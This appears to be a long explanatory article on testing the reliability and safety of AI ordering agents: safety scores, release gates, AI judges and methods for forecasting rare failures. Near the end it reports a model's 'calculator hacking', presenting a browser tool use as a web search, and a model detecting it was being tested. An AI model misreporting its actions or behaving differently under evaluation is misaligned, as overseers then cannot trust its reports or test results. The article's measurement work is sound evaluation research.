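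A high safety score can conceal severe violations, as GPT-5.5's results on τ-bench show. The model broke a rule in 6.4% of conversations, with an average severity of 0.6, so its safety score was 1 − 0.064 × 0.6 = 0.96. A medium violation counts as 0.5, so an average of 0.6 requires at least one violation of the highest severity. The figures are consistent with five violations in 78 conversations, one or two of them at the highest severity. A firm would want to read those transcripts before deploying the model, but it wouldn't know to do so from the score alone.

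GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher, at 0.97, but the difference is about one conversation. A sample of 78 conversations can also miss rare failures. A violation that occurs in 1% of conversations has a 46% chance of not appearing in the sample.

The dashboard's main table averages safety scores over both benchmarks. Every model scored 0.99 or 1.00 on GAIA, where an agent mostly answers questions and has fewer chances to do harm. Averaging raises Claude 3 Haiku's safety score from 0.55 to 0.77, although the model broke a rule in 64% of its airline conversations.

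Rabanser and colleagues also chart how often each model committed violations of each severity. This is more useful to a buyer than the combined score because it distinguishes a few severe violations from many minor ones. But the chart depends on GPT-4o's judgment, and they acknowledge that an AI judge has reliability problems too. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of conversations, these errors would be about as common as GPT-5.5's recorded violations.

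The Princeton researchers argue that their tests could have exposed the weaknesses of Replit's agent and Operator before release. For example, a compliance test would check whether an agent made purchases without the user's confirmation. This is plausible, but the researchers did not run the tests on those systems, and it is easier to choose the right test after an accident.

### Whether better models make reliability measures redundant

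Rabanser and colleagues argue that accuracy guarantees reliability only when it is perfect, and that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. A model that succeeds at everything is automatically consistent, and it can be fully confident without being wrong. On 20 November 2026, the best airline score on OpenRouter's page for *τ²-Bench*, a successor to τ-bench, was 80.0%. OpenRouter runs the test to compare the companies that host models, so a higher score may be possible.

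Two agents with the same success rate can pose different problems. Suppose one agent handles 80% of a wholesaler's products correctly every time and gets the other 20% wrong every time, while a second has a 20% chance of error on every product. The wholesaler can give the products the first agent gets wrong to a human buyer, but this won't work for the second agent because its errors could occur on any product.

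Rabanser and colleagues treat the first agent as the better one, and for most purchasing it probably is. But if the second agent's errors are independent, a majority vote over five attempts would raise its accuracy from 80% to 94%, while the first agent's accuracy would not improve. Voting did little for the Beer Game agents, though, and it can't help once an agent has placed an order.

The objection to the overall score is stronger than Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. Some of their measures rise automatically with raw accuracy, although they describe them as independent of it. An agent that always reports 100% confidence has a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so it becomes more "predictable" just by making fewer mistakes. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, the Brier score accounted for nearly two thirds of the rise in overall reliability on τ-bench.

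Outcome consistency also depends on accuracy. An agent that is right half the time can score anything from 0 to 1, but at 95% accuracy the lowest possible score is (2 × 0.95 − 1)² = 0.81. Very low accuracy raises the minimum too. Claude 3 Haiku answered only 12.9% of the GAIA questions correctly, but its outcome consistency of 0.84 tied for the best of the fifteen models, mainly because it kept failing the same questions.

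So better models will raise the overall score whether or not anyone works on reliability. The objection is much weaker for robustness and safety. A perfect test result covers only the conditions in the test, and an agent that gets 99.9% of its orders right may still make a ruinous mistake in the remaining 0.1%. The measures outside safety don't distinguish that mistake from a harmless one, because they score each task only as a pass or a fail.

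### More autonomy, higher requirements

Rabanser and colleagues propose that firms require more reliability from agents with more autonomy. When a person reviews an agent's output, an inconsistent suggestion is only a nuisance, which helps explain why programmers adopted AI coding assistants despite their mistakes. They say an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when working on its own.

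If the food wholesaler's agent places 50 orders a day with 90% accuracy, an average of five will be wrong. If a buyer reviews every order and catches 95% of the mistakes, one bad order gets through every four days on average. To match that without a reviewer, the agent would have to get 99.5% of its orders right. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that firms set minimum consistency and safety scores that an agent must meet before moving from a pilot to live use, but they do not propose specific numbers.

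How reliable an agent needs to be depends on how much money it could lose as well as how autonomous it is. An unsupervised agent that can spend $20 on napkins can be less reliable than a supervised one that negotiates annual contracts. Human review may also be least effective at preventing the largest losses, which can build up from orders that each look reasonable, as in Foley & Lardner's factory example. A reviewer who catches 95% of ordinary mistakes might catch far fewer of these. Firms that rely on human review should therefore test their reviewers on costly cases too.

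## Release tests: what a run of successes proves

Rabanser and colleagues want firms to set minimum scores for agents but name no numbers. Several proposals from software testing do give numbers, for release tests, or gates, which are sets of runs that an agent must pass before a firm deploys it or a new version of it. To pass the strictest gates, an agent must succeed on every run.

### The zero-failure bound

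Suppose an agent fails in a share p of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs in a row are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. A long clean record is unlikely if p is high, so it counts as evidence against high values of p. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would have produced the record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible:

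95% upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If one run fails, the limit is instead the p at which the chance of zero or one failures is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

| Runs | Upper limit, no failures | Upper limit, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |
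| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% |

After 50 clean runs, 5.8% is the upper limit on an agent's failure rate at 95% confidence, not an estimate of that rate. The agent may never fail, but one that fails 5.8% of the time would also pass 50 runs in a row one time in 20.

To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 5%, a tester needs 59 runs if none fail, or 93 if one does, an increase of nearly 60%. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, propose this kind of test for buyers of control software whose inner workings the vendor keeps secret. They accept 90% confidence, which lowers the numbers to 45 and 77. At that level, a buyer who sees ten failures needs 306 runs.

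These figures assume the tester sets the number of runs in advance. If a team repeats a failed 50-run test until the agent passes, an agent with a 5.8% failure rate has a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore advises teams to write down the release rule before running the first comparison.

How many clean runs are enough depends on what a failure costs. In the earlier example, agent A costs 120 less than agent B in an ordinary run, but a bad run costs A an extra 1,000. A is cheaper on average only if it fails in fewer than 12% of runs, and 24 clean runs would show that. If a bad run cost an extra 100,000, the break-even rate would be 0.12%, which takes about 2,500 clean runs. As a rule of thumb:

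clean runs needed ≈ 3 × extra loss in a bad run ÷ saving in an ordinary run

This only shows that the agent is cheaper on average. A firm that could not survive the loss would want more runs.

### Ten reruns, or fifty

*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026) starts from a written specification of what an agent must do. One AI coding agent turns the specification into tests, and another rewrites the agent's prompt until the agent passes them. For live use, Rehan recommends running each ordinary test 10 times and requiring at least 90% success. For high-risk tests, such as those involving personal data, he recommends 50 runs with no failures.

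The 10-run test is lenient. Agent A, which fails one run in ten, would pass it 74% of the time, and an agent that fails one run in five would pass it 38% of the time. The 50-run test is much harder to pass by luck, but an agent that passes could still fail 5.8% of its runs. At that rate, if each run is one order, a wholesaler placing 50 orders a day could have about three bad ones.

The zero-failure rule becomes strict when a firm has many high-risk tests. Twenty tests of 50 runs each make 1,000 runs, and an agent that fails once in 1,000 runs on average would pass them all only 37% of the time. The firm could therefore reject an agent that makes fewer mistakes than its own purchasing staff.

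Rehan did not try either rerun rule. Building and testing one version of an agent took 30 to 60 minutes, and Rehan expects reruns to multiply that time.

### Several successes in a row

Other gates use pass^k, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all k attempts. If an agent has a 99% chance of success on every task, its pass^5 is 0.99⁵ = 95%, and its pass^100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37%. At 50 orders a day, this agent would get through two days without a mistake only 37% of the time.

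An average success rate is not enough to calculate pass^k, because some tasks are easier than others. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that a low-cost model succeeded in 29.6% of attempts at airline service tasks and had a pass^5 of 8.0%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^5 would have been 0.2%. The model must have been dependable on a few tasks and poor on most.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) requires a pass^k of 100% on prohibited actions, with k between 3 and 5. Five clean attempts at a single case prove little, since the upper limit on the failure rate for that case is 45%. More cases give better evidence. In Song's worked example, an agent that approves product reviews faces 20 cases containing personal data, with five attempts at each. If all 100 attempts are clean, the upper limit on the average failure rate over those 20 cases is 3%.

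The example also shows why prohibited actions need their own gate. A new prompt raises the agent's overall score from 91.0% to 93.5%, but the agent now approves personal data in three of the 20 cases, so the gate blocks the release. Song made up these numbers to illustrate the method.

### Pass, fail or inconclusive

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adds a third verdict for cases where there is too little evidence to pass or fail the agent. The software calculates a 95% confidence interval, a range of success rates compatible with the agent's results. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

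Bhardwaj gives an example with a required rate of 85%, in which the agent succeeds in 45 of 50 trials. The interval comes from a standard formula, the Wilson score interval:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed success rate of 0.90, n is 50, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. This gives (0.938 ± 0.092) ÷ 1.077, or about 79% to 96%. The interval contains 85%, so the result is inconclusive even though the agent scored 90%. With 90 successes in 100 trials, the lower end rises to 83%, which is still too low. With 180 in 200, the lower end is just over 85%, so the agent passes.

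In a 50-trial test, an agent passes with at least 48 successes and fails with 37 or fewer. An agent whose true success rate is 90% would pass only about 11% of the time. Bhardwaj's gate sends the inconclusive results in between to a person, so a firm that runs few trials will leave many of its release decisions to human judgment. That seems better than treating an inconclusive test as conclusive, but it saves less work than a firm might expect from an automatic gate.

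The rule requires many trials to show a low failure rate. With 50 successes in 50 trials, the lower end of the interval is only 93%. To show a success rate of 99.9%, an agent would need about 3,840 trials without a failure.

To save money, Bhardwaj also uses a sequential test, which checks the evidence after every trial and stops once the evidence is strong enough. It needed about 22 trials on average, where a fixed test used 100. But 22 trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 12.7%, so this method is suited to detecting large drops in quality.

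Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials with five models, but the agents in the comparison of testing methods passed every time, so the experiment could not show whether the gate catches a real decline. A separate method, which compares features such as the tools used and the length of the output, detected changes in behavior 86% of the time. But a change in behavior can be an improvement, such as when a purchasing agent starts checking deliveries before it reorders.

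### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume that the runs are independent, the test cases resemble real ones, the judge scores correctly, and the agent stays the same. Each assumption can fail when agents place orders.

Runs are not independent if they share a cause of failure. Suppose a wholesaler tests its agent on five past demand patterns, ten times each, and the agent always fails under certain patterns and never under others. The 50 runs then provide only five independent pieces of evidence, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 45%, not 5.8%. Bhardwaj notes that some model providers store answers and return them for identical inputs, which also reduces the number of independent runs.

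Unrepresentative test cases can make risk look lower or higher than it is. GS and colleagues found a large underestimate with a simulated robot, which failed in 2.9% of 10,000 runs and passed their test. When they added random errors to its sensors and movements, it failed in 68% of runs. A purchasing agent that gets late or duplicated stock records faces the same kind of change, although the robot's controller is not a language model.

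A test that overrepresents difficult cases can exaggerate the risk. Suppose an agent mishandles 10% of lost shipments and 0.1% of other orders. If lost shipments make up 30% of the test but 1% of real orders, the failure rate will be about 3% on the test but 0.2% on real orders. A firm can correct for this by reporting the failure rate for each type of case separately and weighting it by that type's share of real orders.

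Tuning an agent to its tests also makes it look better than it is. To measure this, Rehan kept some tests hidden during development. The first versions of four agents passed an average of 97% of the hidden tests. After Rehan changed the requirements, the successfully updated agents passed all the visible tests but only 78% of the hidden ones. The new version of one agent, which approves expenses, had to send amounts above a spending cap to a manager. Only one of three attempts to build that version succeeded.

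The judge, whether a person or a program, may miss failures. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) found that AI judges approved between 38% and 94% of wrong answers when asked once about each. If a judge misses 38% of failures at random, the upper limit on the failure rate after 50 apparently clean runs rises from 5.8% to 9.4%. If it misses 94%, the limit is 97%, so the test proves almost nothing. More runs do not reduce the judge's bias. An overly strict judge blocks good agents.

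A fixed check against the order database is more dependable than an AI judge that reads the agent's summary, because the summary may not mention that an order went out twice. But the check can make the same mistake as the agent. Song describes software that treats a missing record as zero. If the agent and the checker both read a missing stock record as an empty shelf, a needless order will pass. And often no one can tell whether an order was too large until the goods have sold.

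The testing software can also have faults. *From Software Factory to Solution Factory* (2026) lists ten defects in the scripts and prompts that decided whether software-writing agents had passed their tests. One gate accepted a test's name even when it appeared only in a comment. The project's automated checks found none of the ten defects. As a partial remedy, Rehan deliberately damages an agent's prompt, for example by telling the agent to approve expenses without a receipt, and checks whether the tests detect the change. The tests caught about 96% of such changes in the first versions of the agents, but repeatedly missed one that let an agent skip looking up the instructions for handling a system failure.

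Finally, an agent or its inputs can change after it passes the tests. A provider can update the model, an engineer can edit the prompt, or a supplier can start quoting prices per pallet instead of per case. The risk may rise or fall, but the old runs no longer measure it. Song therefore treats a forced change of model as a new release that has to pass the tests again. Changes also limit what a firm can learn from live use. A wholesaler with 50 orders a day and a new model every three months collects about 4,500 orders per version. If none of them fails, that is enough to show a failure rate below about 0.07%.

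### What release tests catch

These tests are useful because most faults are not rare. Fifty runs have a 99% chance of exposing a fault that occurs in one run out of ten, and a 92% chance for one in twenty. The chance falls to 39% for a fault that occurs once in 100 runs and 5% for one in 1,000. A firm that skips testing because it can't rule out rare disasters will also miss frequent mistakes.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends starting with a test of five to ten tasks from past work whose results a program can check, then adding tasks when failures occur in live use. For a wholesaler, the first tasks might come from ten past mornings when buyers made costly mistakes. Repeating the test after every change shows whether a fix for one problem has brought back another.

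*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a gate that checked more than 20 internal releases of a marketing assistant over four weeks, using 59 to 133 test conversations each time. It flagged two builds for immediate rejection, both of which had stopped citing sources for many of their claims. The other four measures, including task success and safety, would not have blocked them. An AI judge's verdicts barely agreed with the gate's (a score of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), partly because the judge could not detect slow responses or requests sent to the wrong component. A gate that uses several different measures is therefore likely to catch more problems than a gate that relies on a single judge.

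Repeated testing can also cost less if each round runs only some of the cases. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. Running 200 adaptively chosen questions, about 39% of the full set, was enough to estimate the agent's overall score to within about one percentage point on average. The method works because results on some questions predict results on others, so it is much less useful for finding a rare failure that only one of the omitted questions would have triggered.

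### Whether passing predicts success in use

No published study appears to show that agents that pass these gates later cause fewer costly failures. Rehan's and Bhardwaj's experiments could not show this, and Song reports no field results. Maiorano's gate ran only on internal releases. Its two rejected builds never reached customers, so nobody knows what losses they would have caused.

Evidence from related areas is discouraging. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) compares public and hidden rankings from an agent competition with 149 teams. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.69 for the 20 teams compared on planning, but −0.13 for the 13 teams compared on carrying out tasks, where the public ranking did not predict the hidden one. The hidden rankings also came from tests, and conditions in a live business could differ from the public tests even more.

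*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) examines when a software team can release a change without a live experiment. For that, improvements in test scores must predict improvements in real results, which is different from the test agreeing with human judges. In 183 past changes from the media site Upworthy, this link was so weak that every one needed a live experiment under Schultzberg's example rule. Those changes did not involve purchasing agents, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a better test score means a better result.

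Most firms do not yet depend on automated release tests alone. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that 74% of the agents surveyed relied mainly on human evaluation, and 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Such agents produce little evidence about how well a release test predicts failures without human supervision.

### Failures too rare to test for

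To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in a million orders, a firm needs about three million runs without a failure. A wholesaler placing 50 orders a day would take 164 years to collect them. Simulated runs are faster, and Bhardwaj's cost about three cents each, so three million would cost about $90,000. Bhardwaj gives $5 to $15 per run for a complex agent, which would raise the total to between $15 million and $45 million. The provider would probably replace the model before the firm could use the result for long. The simulated runs would also miss any failure whose trigger was not in the simulation.

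A guardrail is more reliable than release testing for preventing any disaster the firm can describe in advance. *Reason Less, Verify More* points out that a fixed rule blocks a forbidden action every time the rule applies, however often the model attempts it. The firm can check a limit on order size with ordinary software tests, without measuring how often the agent would try to exceed it. To estimate the probability of rare losses that no simple rule covers, the firm has to extrapolate from the less severe failures it can observe.

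## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in testing

A failure that never appears in testing can still be likely in use. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of making a ruinous mistake on each order, independently of the others. Over a million orders, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63%. A chain of 1,000 stores, each placing 50 orders a day, would reach a million orders in 20 days.

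Ruling out such a failure with clean runs alone would take about three million runs, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each one. They extrapolate from small failure probabilities, make failures artificially common and then correct the estimate, or replay past use with a new model.

### Extrapolating to larger deployments

An ordinary test records only whether the model failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by Anthropic researchers, instead estimates how likely the model is to fail on each test query, which is called the query's elicitation probability. For the wholesaler, a query might be one morning's sales and stock figures. If the agent is given the same figures 1,000 times and places a ruinous order three times, the elicitation probability for that morning is about 0.3%. A test that ran those figures once would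 almost certainly have recorded a pass.

A few queries usually carry most of the risk. A large deployment includes more unusual queries than a test does, so its worst query is probably worse than any in the test. To predict how much worse, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the far end of a distribution comes to resemble one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel, which gives a simple rule:

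−log p = C ÷ nᵏ

Here p is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, and C and k are constants. The researchers estimate C and k by fitting a straight line to the ten riskiest test queries, with −log(−log p) on one axis and log n on the other, and then extend the line to the size of the deployment.

Suppose in a test of 1,000 mornings, one morning in 100 has a failure probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has one above one in 10,000. In base 10, −log p falls by a third, from 6 to 4, as n grows from 100 to 1,000. The rule implies that it falls by a third again each time n grows another tenfold.

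| Number of mornings (n) | −log p | Failure probability on the worst morning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% |

Jones and colleagues use the fitted line to forecast three quantities:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.
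- Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each query once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If the agent has a 50% chance of failing on one morning and a one-in-10,000 chance on each of 999 others, the worst-query risk is 50%, the behavior frequency at a threshold of 10% is one in 1,000, and the aggregate risk is 55%. If the bad morning were like the others, the worst-query risk would drop to 0.01%, but the aggregate risk would still be 9.5%. Over 10,000 such mornings, the aggregate risk would be 63%, so a firm that looked only for individually dangerous situations would find none and would still probably have a failure.

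The main experiments tested whether Claude models would give out dangerous chemical or biological information. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have been far off. In many of these cases, though, both the forecast and the true probability were tiny, so even a factor of 50 may not change a decision.

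A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. That difference probably matters more to a buyer than the average error, because an underestimate can lead the buyer to deploy an agent it should have rejected.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which software can calculate from the model in a single pass. This does not work for an ordering agent, because a ruinous order has no fixed wording and may come after dozens of steps. The tester has to rerun the agent and count the ruinous orders. Jones and colleagues also tried repeated sampling, which takes more computation, with at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 queries. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would fail more than half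 the time.

Rerunning an agent 100 times on each of 1,000 mornings would take 100,000 runs. At the prices Bhardwaj gives, they would cost about $3,000 for a simple agent and at least $500,000 for a complex one. And if the agent fails one time in 10,000 on a given morning, 100 reruns of that morning would probably show no failures.

### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling can measure such small probabilities with far fewer runs. The tester samples from an altered copy of the model in which the failure is common, then gives each failure a weight to correct for the alteration:

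weight = probability of the output from the real model ÷ probability of the same output from the altered copy

estimated failure rate = sum of the failures' weights ÷ number of samples

Suppose the wholesaler's agent can place a ruinous order either by confusing pallets with cases or by reordering a shipment that is only late.

| Failure | Real model | Altered copy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confuses pallets with cases | 0.002% | 5% | 0.0004 |
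| Reorders a late shipment | 0.008% | 20% | 0.0004 |
| Either | 0.01% | 25% | |

In 500 samples, the altered copy fails about 125 times. Weighting each failure by 0.0004 gives an estimate of 125 × 0.0004 ÷ 500 = 0.01%, which is the true rate. With 500 samples from the real model, there is a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

The method works well here because the altered copy makes both failures more common by the same factor. Suppose another copy confuses pallets with cases 25% of the time but reorders a late shipment only 0.001% of the time. Each pallet mistake then has a weight of 0.00008, and each reorder has a weight of 8. A typical batch of 500 contains 125 pallet mistakes and no reorders, so the estimate is 0.002%, a fifth of the true rate. About one batch in 200 contains a reorder, which raises the estimate to 1.6%, 160 times the true rate. The average over many batches is correct,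 but a tester who runs only one will get a badly wrong estimate, with no sign of the error in the data.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested importance sampling on five open models and 313 harmful requests, comparing it with ordinary sampling of 10,000 answers to each request. Importance sampling gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000.

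With one ordinary sample per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 samples per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them and Qwen to 64%.

These samples also limit the comparison. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which 10,000 answers included no harmful one. At a rate of one in 10,000, the comparison depends on about one observed failure, which is compatible with a true rate from one in 1,800 to one in 400,000. The savings are therefore well supported for moderately rare failures but uncertain for rarer ones.

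An accurate estimate for one request may also be a poor estimate for a similar one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model under test. For one request to Phi-4, the rewording with the largest effect raised the estimated probability from about one in a million to 19%. A wholesaler that measured its agent's failure rate on one layout of the stock report could not assume that the rate would be the same for another layout.

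### Newer methods for rarer failures

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) extended importance sampling to events as rare as one in a billion. Direct sampling would need about 100 billion outputs to measure such a rate to within 10%. To check their estimates, the researchers chose events whose probability they could calculate another way, mainly whether a particular word appears in a short passage. A model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so adding up the target word's probabilities at each position in ordinary passages gives a precise answer even if the word never appears.

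For events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the computation needed to prepare the altered copy. With GPT-2 Small and 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for a typical event fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value. That is impressive for a one-in-a-billion event, but an error that large could mean predicting one disaster every 16 years when the true rate is one a year. Both models tested were also small, and there would be no similar way to calculate the true value to check an estimate of how often an agent bankrupts a wholesaler.

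In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) searched for rare outputs by repeatedly rewriting the end of a text and keeping some of the changes. They used this method to estimate how often a small story-writing model produces text that is very hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried the approach on their own events, it found none that were rarer than about one in 100,000. Small changes to an ordinary output may never produce a failure that looks nothing like it.

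*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses one altered copy of a model to estimate how often the model itself fails. The method measures the copy's failure rate, calculates how fast the logarithm of that rate changes with the amount of alteration, and extrapolates in a straight line back to the original model. The paper tests this on insecure code written by versions of Qwen3-8B, comparing the estimates with 41 directly measured failure rates. With about 1,000 checked outputs for each altered copy, 37 of the 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the measured rate. The rarest failures occurred a few times in 100,000 outputs, and measuring such a rate directly can take hundreds of thousands of outputs.

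They also applied importance sampling to the same outputs, and the problem in the pallet example occurred in practice. For one programming task, none of the real model's failures matched any that the altered copy produced. Importance sampling put the failure rate at 1.3% of its true value, while the straight line overestimated it by 31%. When the altered copy produced nearly all the real failures, importance sampling was usually better, and the straight line was once too high by a factor of five. Reichherzer and colleagues could tell these cases apart only because they had counted the real failures, which is the work a tester would use the method to avoid. A large gap between the two estimates does at least show that one or both are far off.

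Importance sampling and the straight-line method both need the model's internal probabilities. A firm that rents a closed model usually cannot get these, so it would depend on the developer to run the test. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's responses. It estimates the probability of a rare event by reaching it through a series of less extreme events and multiplying the probabilities of each step.

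A wholesaler with a simulator could use the same idea. Suppose 10% of simulated demand patterns lead to a cost above 2,000. The wholesaler generates new patterns with costs above 2,000 and finds that 10% of them cost more than 4,000. It then generates new patterns with costs above 4,000 and finds that 10% of those cost more than 8,000. The estimated probability of a cost above 8,000 is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. With 200 runs at each stage, this estimate takes about 600 runs, while direct sampling would need about 10,000 to see ten such costs.

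Eshra and colleagues used this approach to study excessively long or repetitive answers from 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. They generated the prompts artificially and warn that the probabilities are for comparing models, not estimating rates in real use. The approach also requires failures that vary in degree. An agent can overspend by a little or a lot, but it may delete the order history without any earlier near miss.

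### Testing the steps that matter most

Testing complete runs is an inefficient way to measure rare losses if few runs reach the step where the losses begin. Bourigault and colleagues developed Tail-Influence Sampling (TIS) for workflows in which a tester can run each step separately. The wholesaler might separately test how its agent forecasts demand, responds to a late delivery and chooses a quantity. A program then combines the results to calculate the distribution of outcomes for the whole workflow and the CVaR, which is the average outcome over the worst share of runs.

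TIS decides how many tests each step gets. For a large number of tests:

average squared error of the CVaR estimate ≈ sum over steps of σ² ÷ n

The error is the sum of σ² ÷ n over the steps, where n is the number of tests of a step and σ is its tail influence, which measures how much the randomness in that step affects the CVaR estimate. The error is lowest when each step's share of the tests is proportional to its σ. Suppose the late-delivery step has a σ of 9, the quantity step has a σ of 1, and the firm can run 100 tests. Splitting the tests equally gives an error of 81 ÷ 50 + 1 ÷ 50 = 1.64. Running 90 on the late-delivery step and 10 on the quantity step gives 81 ÷ 90 + 1 ÷ 10 = 1.00, which is 39% lower with the same number of tests.

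The tester does not know σ in advance, so TIS begins with a small pilot that tests every step equally. If the pilot misses a rare bad outcome, the most dangerous step looks harmless and gets too few of the remaining tests. A more cautious version, anchored TIS, averages the share of tests TIS recommends for each step with a share based on how often a run reaches that step.

Bourigault and colleagues tested TIS on simulated inventory problems, with CVaR covering the worst 10% of runs. In a problem with seasonal demand, the average squared error of TIS was about 70% lower than that of complete runs for the same amount of simulation. TIS also beat complete runs in all 18 combinations of supply disruption probability (from 1% to 12%), loss size and ordering rule. These tests involved purchasing, but the ordering policies were fixed rules, so the results do not show how TIS performs on language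 models.

In other tests, language models answered a question and then reviewed their answer several times. Plain TIS did worse than equal testing for two of six models in the longest of the original general-knowledge reviews. Anchored TIS corrected this, and in six-call reviews of financial calculations by Phi-4-mini it had 36% to 71% less squared error than complete runs. With Qwen3-4B, complete runs still did better in the three-call financial reviews. The researchers sampled from recorded answers instead of calling the models live.

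TIS may not help much with the rarest disasters. When failures are rarer than the tail share, CVaR can rise and fall with the mean, in which case a simpler method that targets the mean chooses the same tests. A smaller tail share would avoid this, but a small pilot is most likely to miss outcomes that rare.

### Replaying past use

A developer can use records of an earlier model's conversations to test how a new model behaves in the same situations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's version of this method, called deployment simulation. OpenAI takes a random sample of past conversations, removes the old model's last reply from each and has the new model write another. An AI grader counts how often each kind of misbehavior occurs in the new replies, and OpenAI uses these counts to forecast the rates after release.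 Once the model is released, OpenAI runs the same grader on real conversations to check the forecast.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) summarizes a study that used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior. The forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. When a rate rose or fell by at least that much between models, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time.

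For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Among the 11 rates that changed substantially, the forecasts were closer than this assumption for eight. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real software.

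OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million messages has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. A failure in one of every 200,000 orders would occur once every 11 years at the wholesaler, but 44 times a year on a platform that handles 8.8 million orders a year, as Choco does.

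Few buyers have as many records as OpenAI. Three years of the wholesaler's orders come to about 55,000, and replaying all of them without a failure would show only that the rate is below about one in 18,000. A software vendor that serves many wholesalers could test for rarer failures if its customers let it use their records.

Replaying real records also makes a model less likely to detect that it is being tested, as Claude Fable 5.2 did on Vending-Bench 2. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of samples from traditional evaluations.

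Agents are harder to replay than chats because their tools can change real systems. Letting an untested model place real orders could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore tried having another language model simulate the tools, using 120,000 records of coding agents working for its employees. The simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. When GPT-5.4 was asked to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. When the simulator lacked those resources, GPT-5.4 chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time.

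Simulated GPT-5.4 agents also misbehaved about as often as the real ones. This shows the simulation was realistic for a model OpenAI had already deployed, but forecasting a new model's behavior is a harder test.

### Applying these methods to ordering agents

| Study | What it tested | Did it test agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Single answers and multiple-choice questions | No |
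| Angell and colleagues | Single answers | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Words in short passages | No |
| Dorman and colleagues | Short stories | No |
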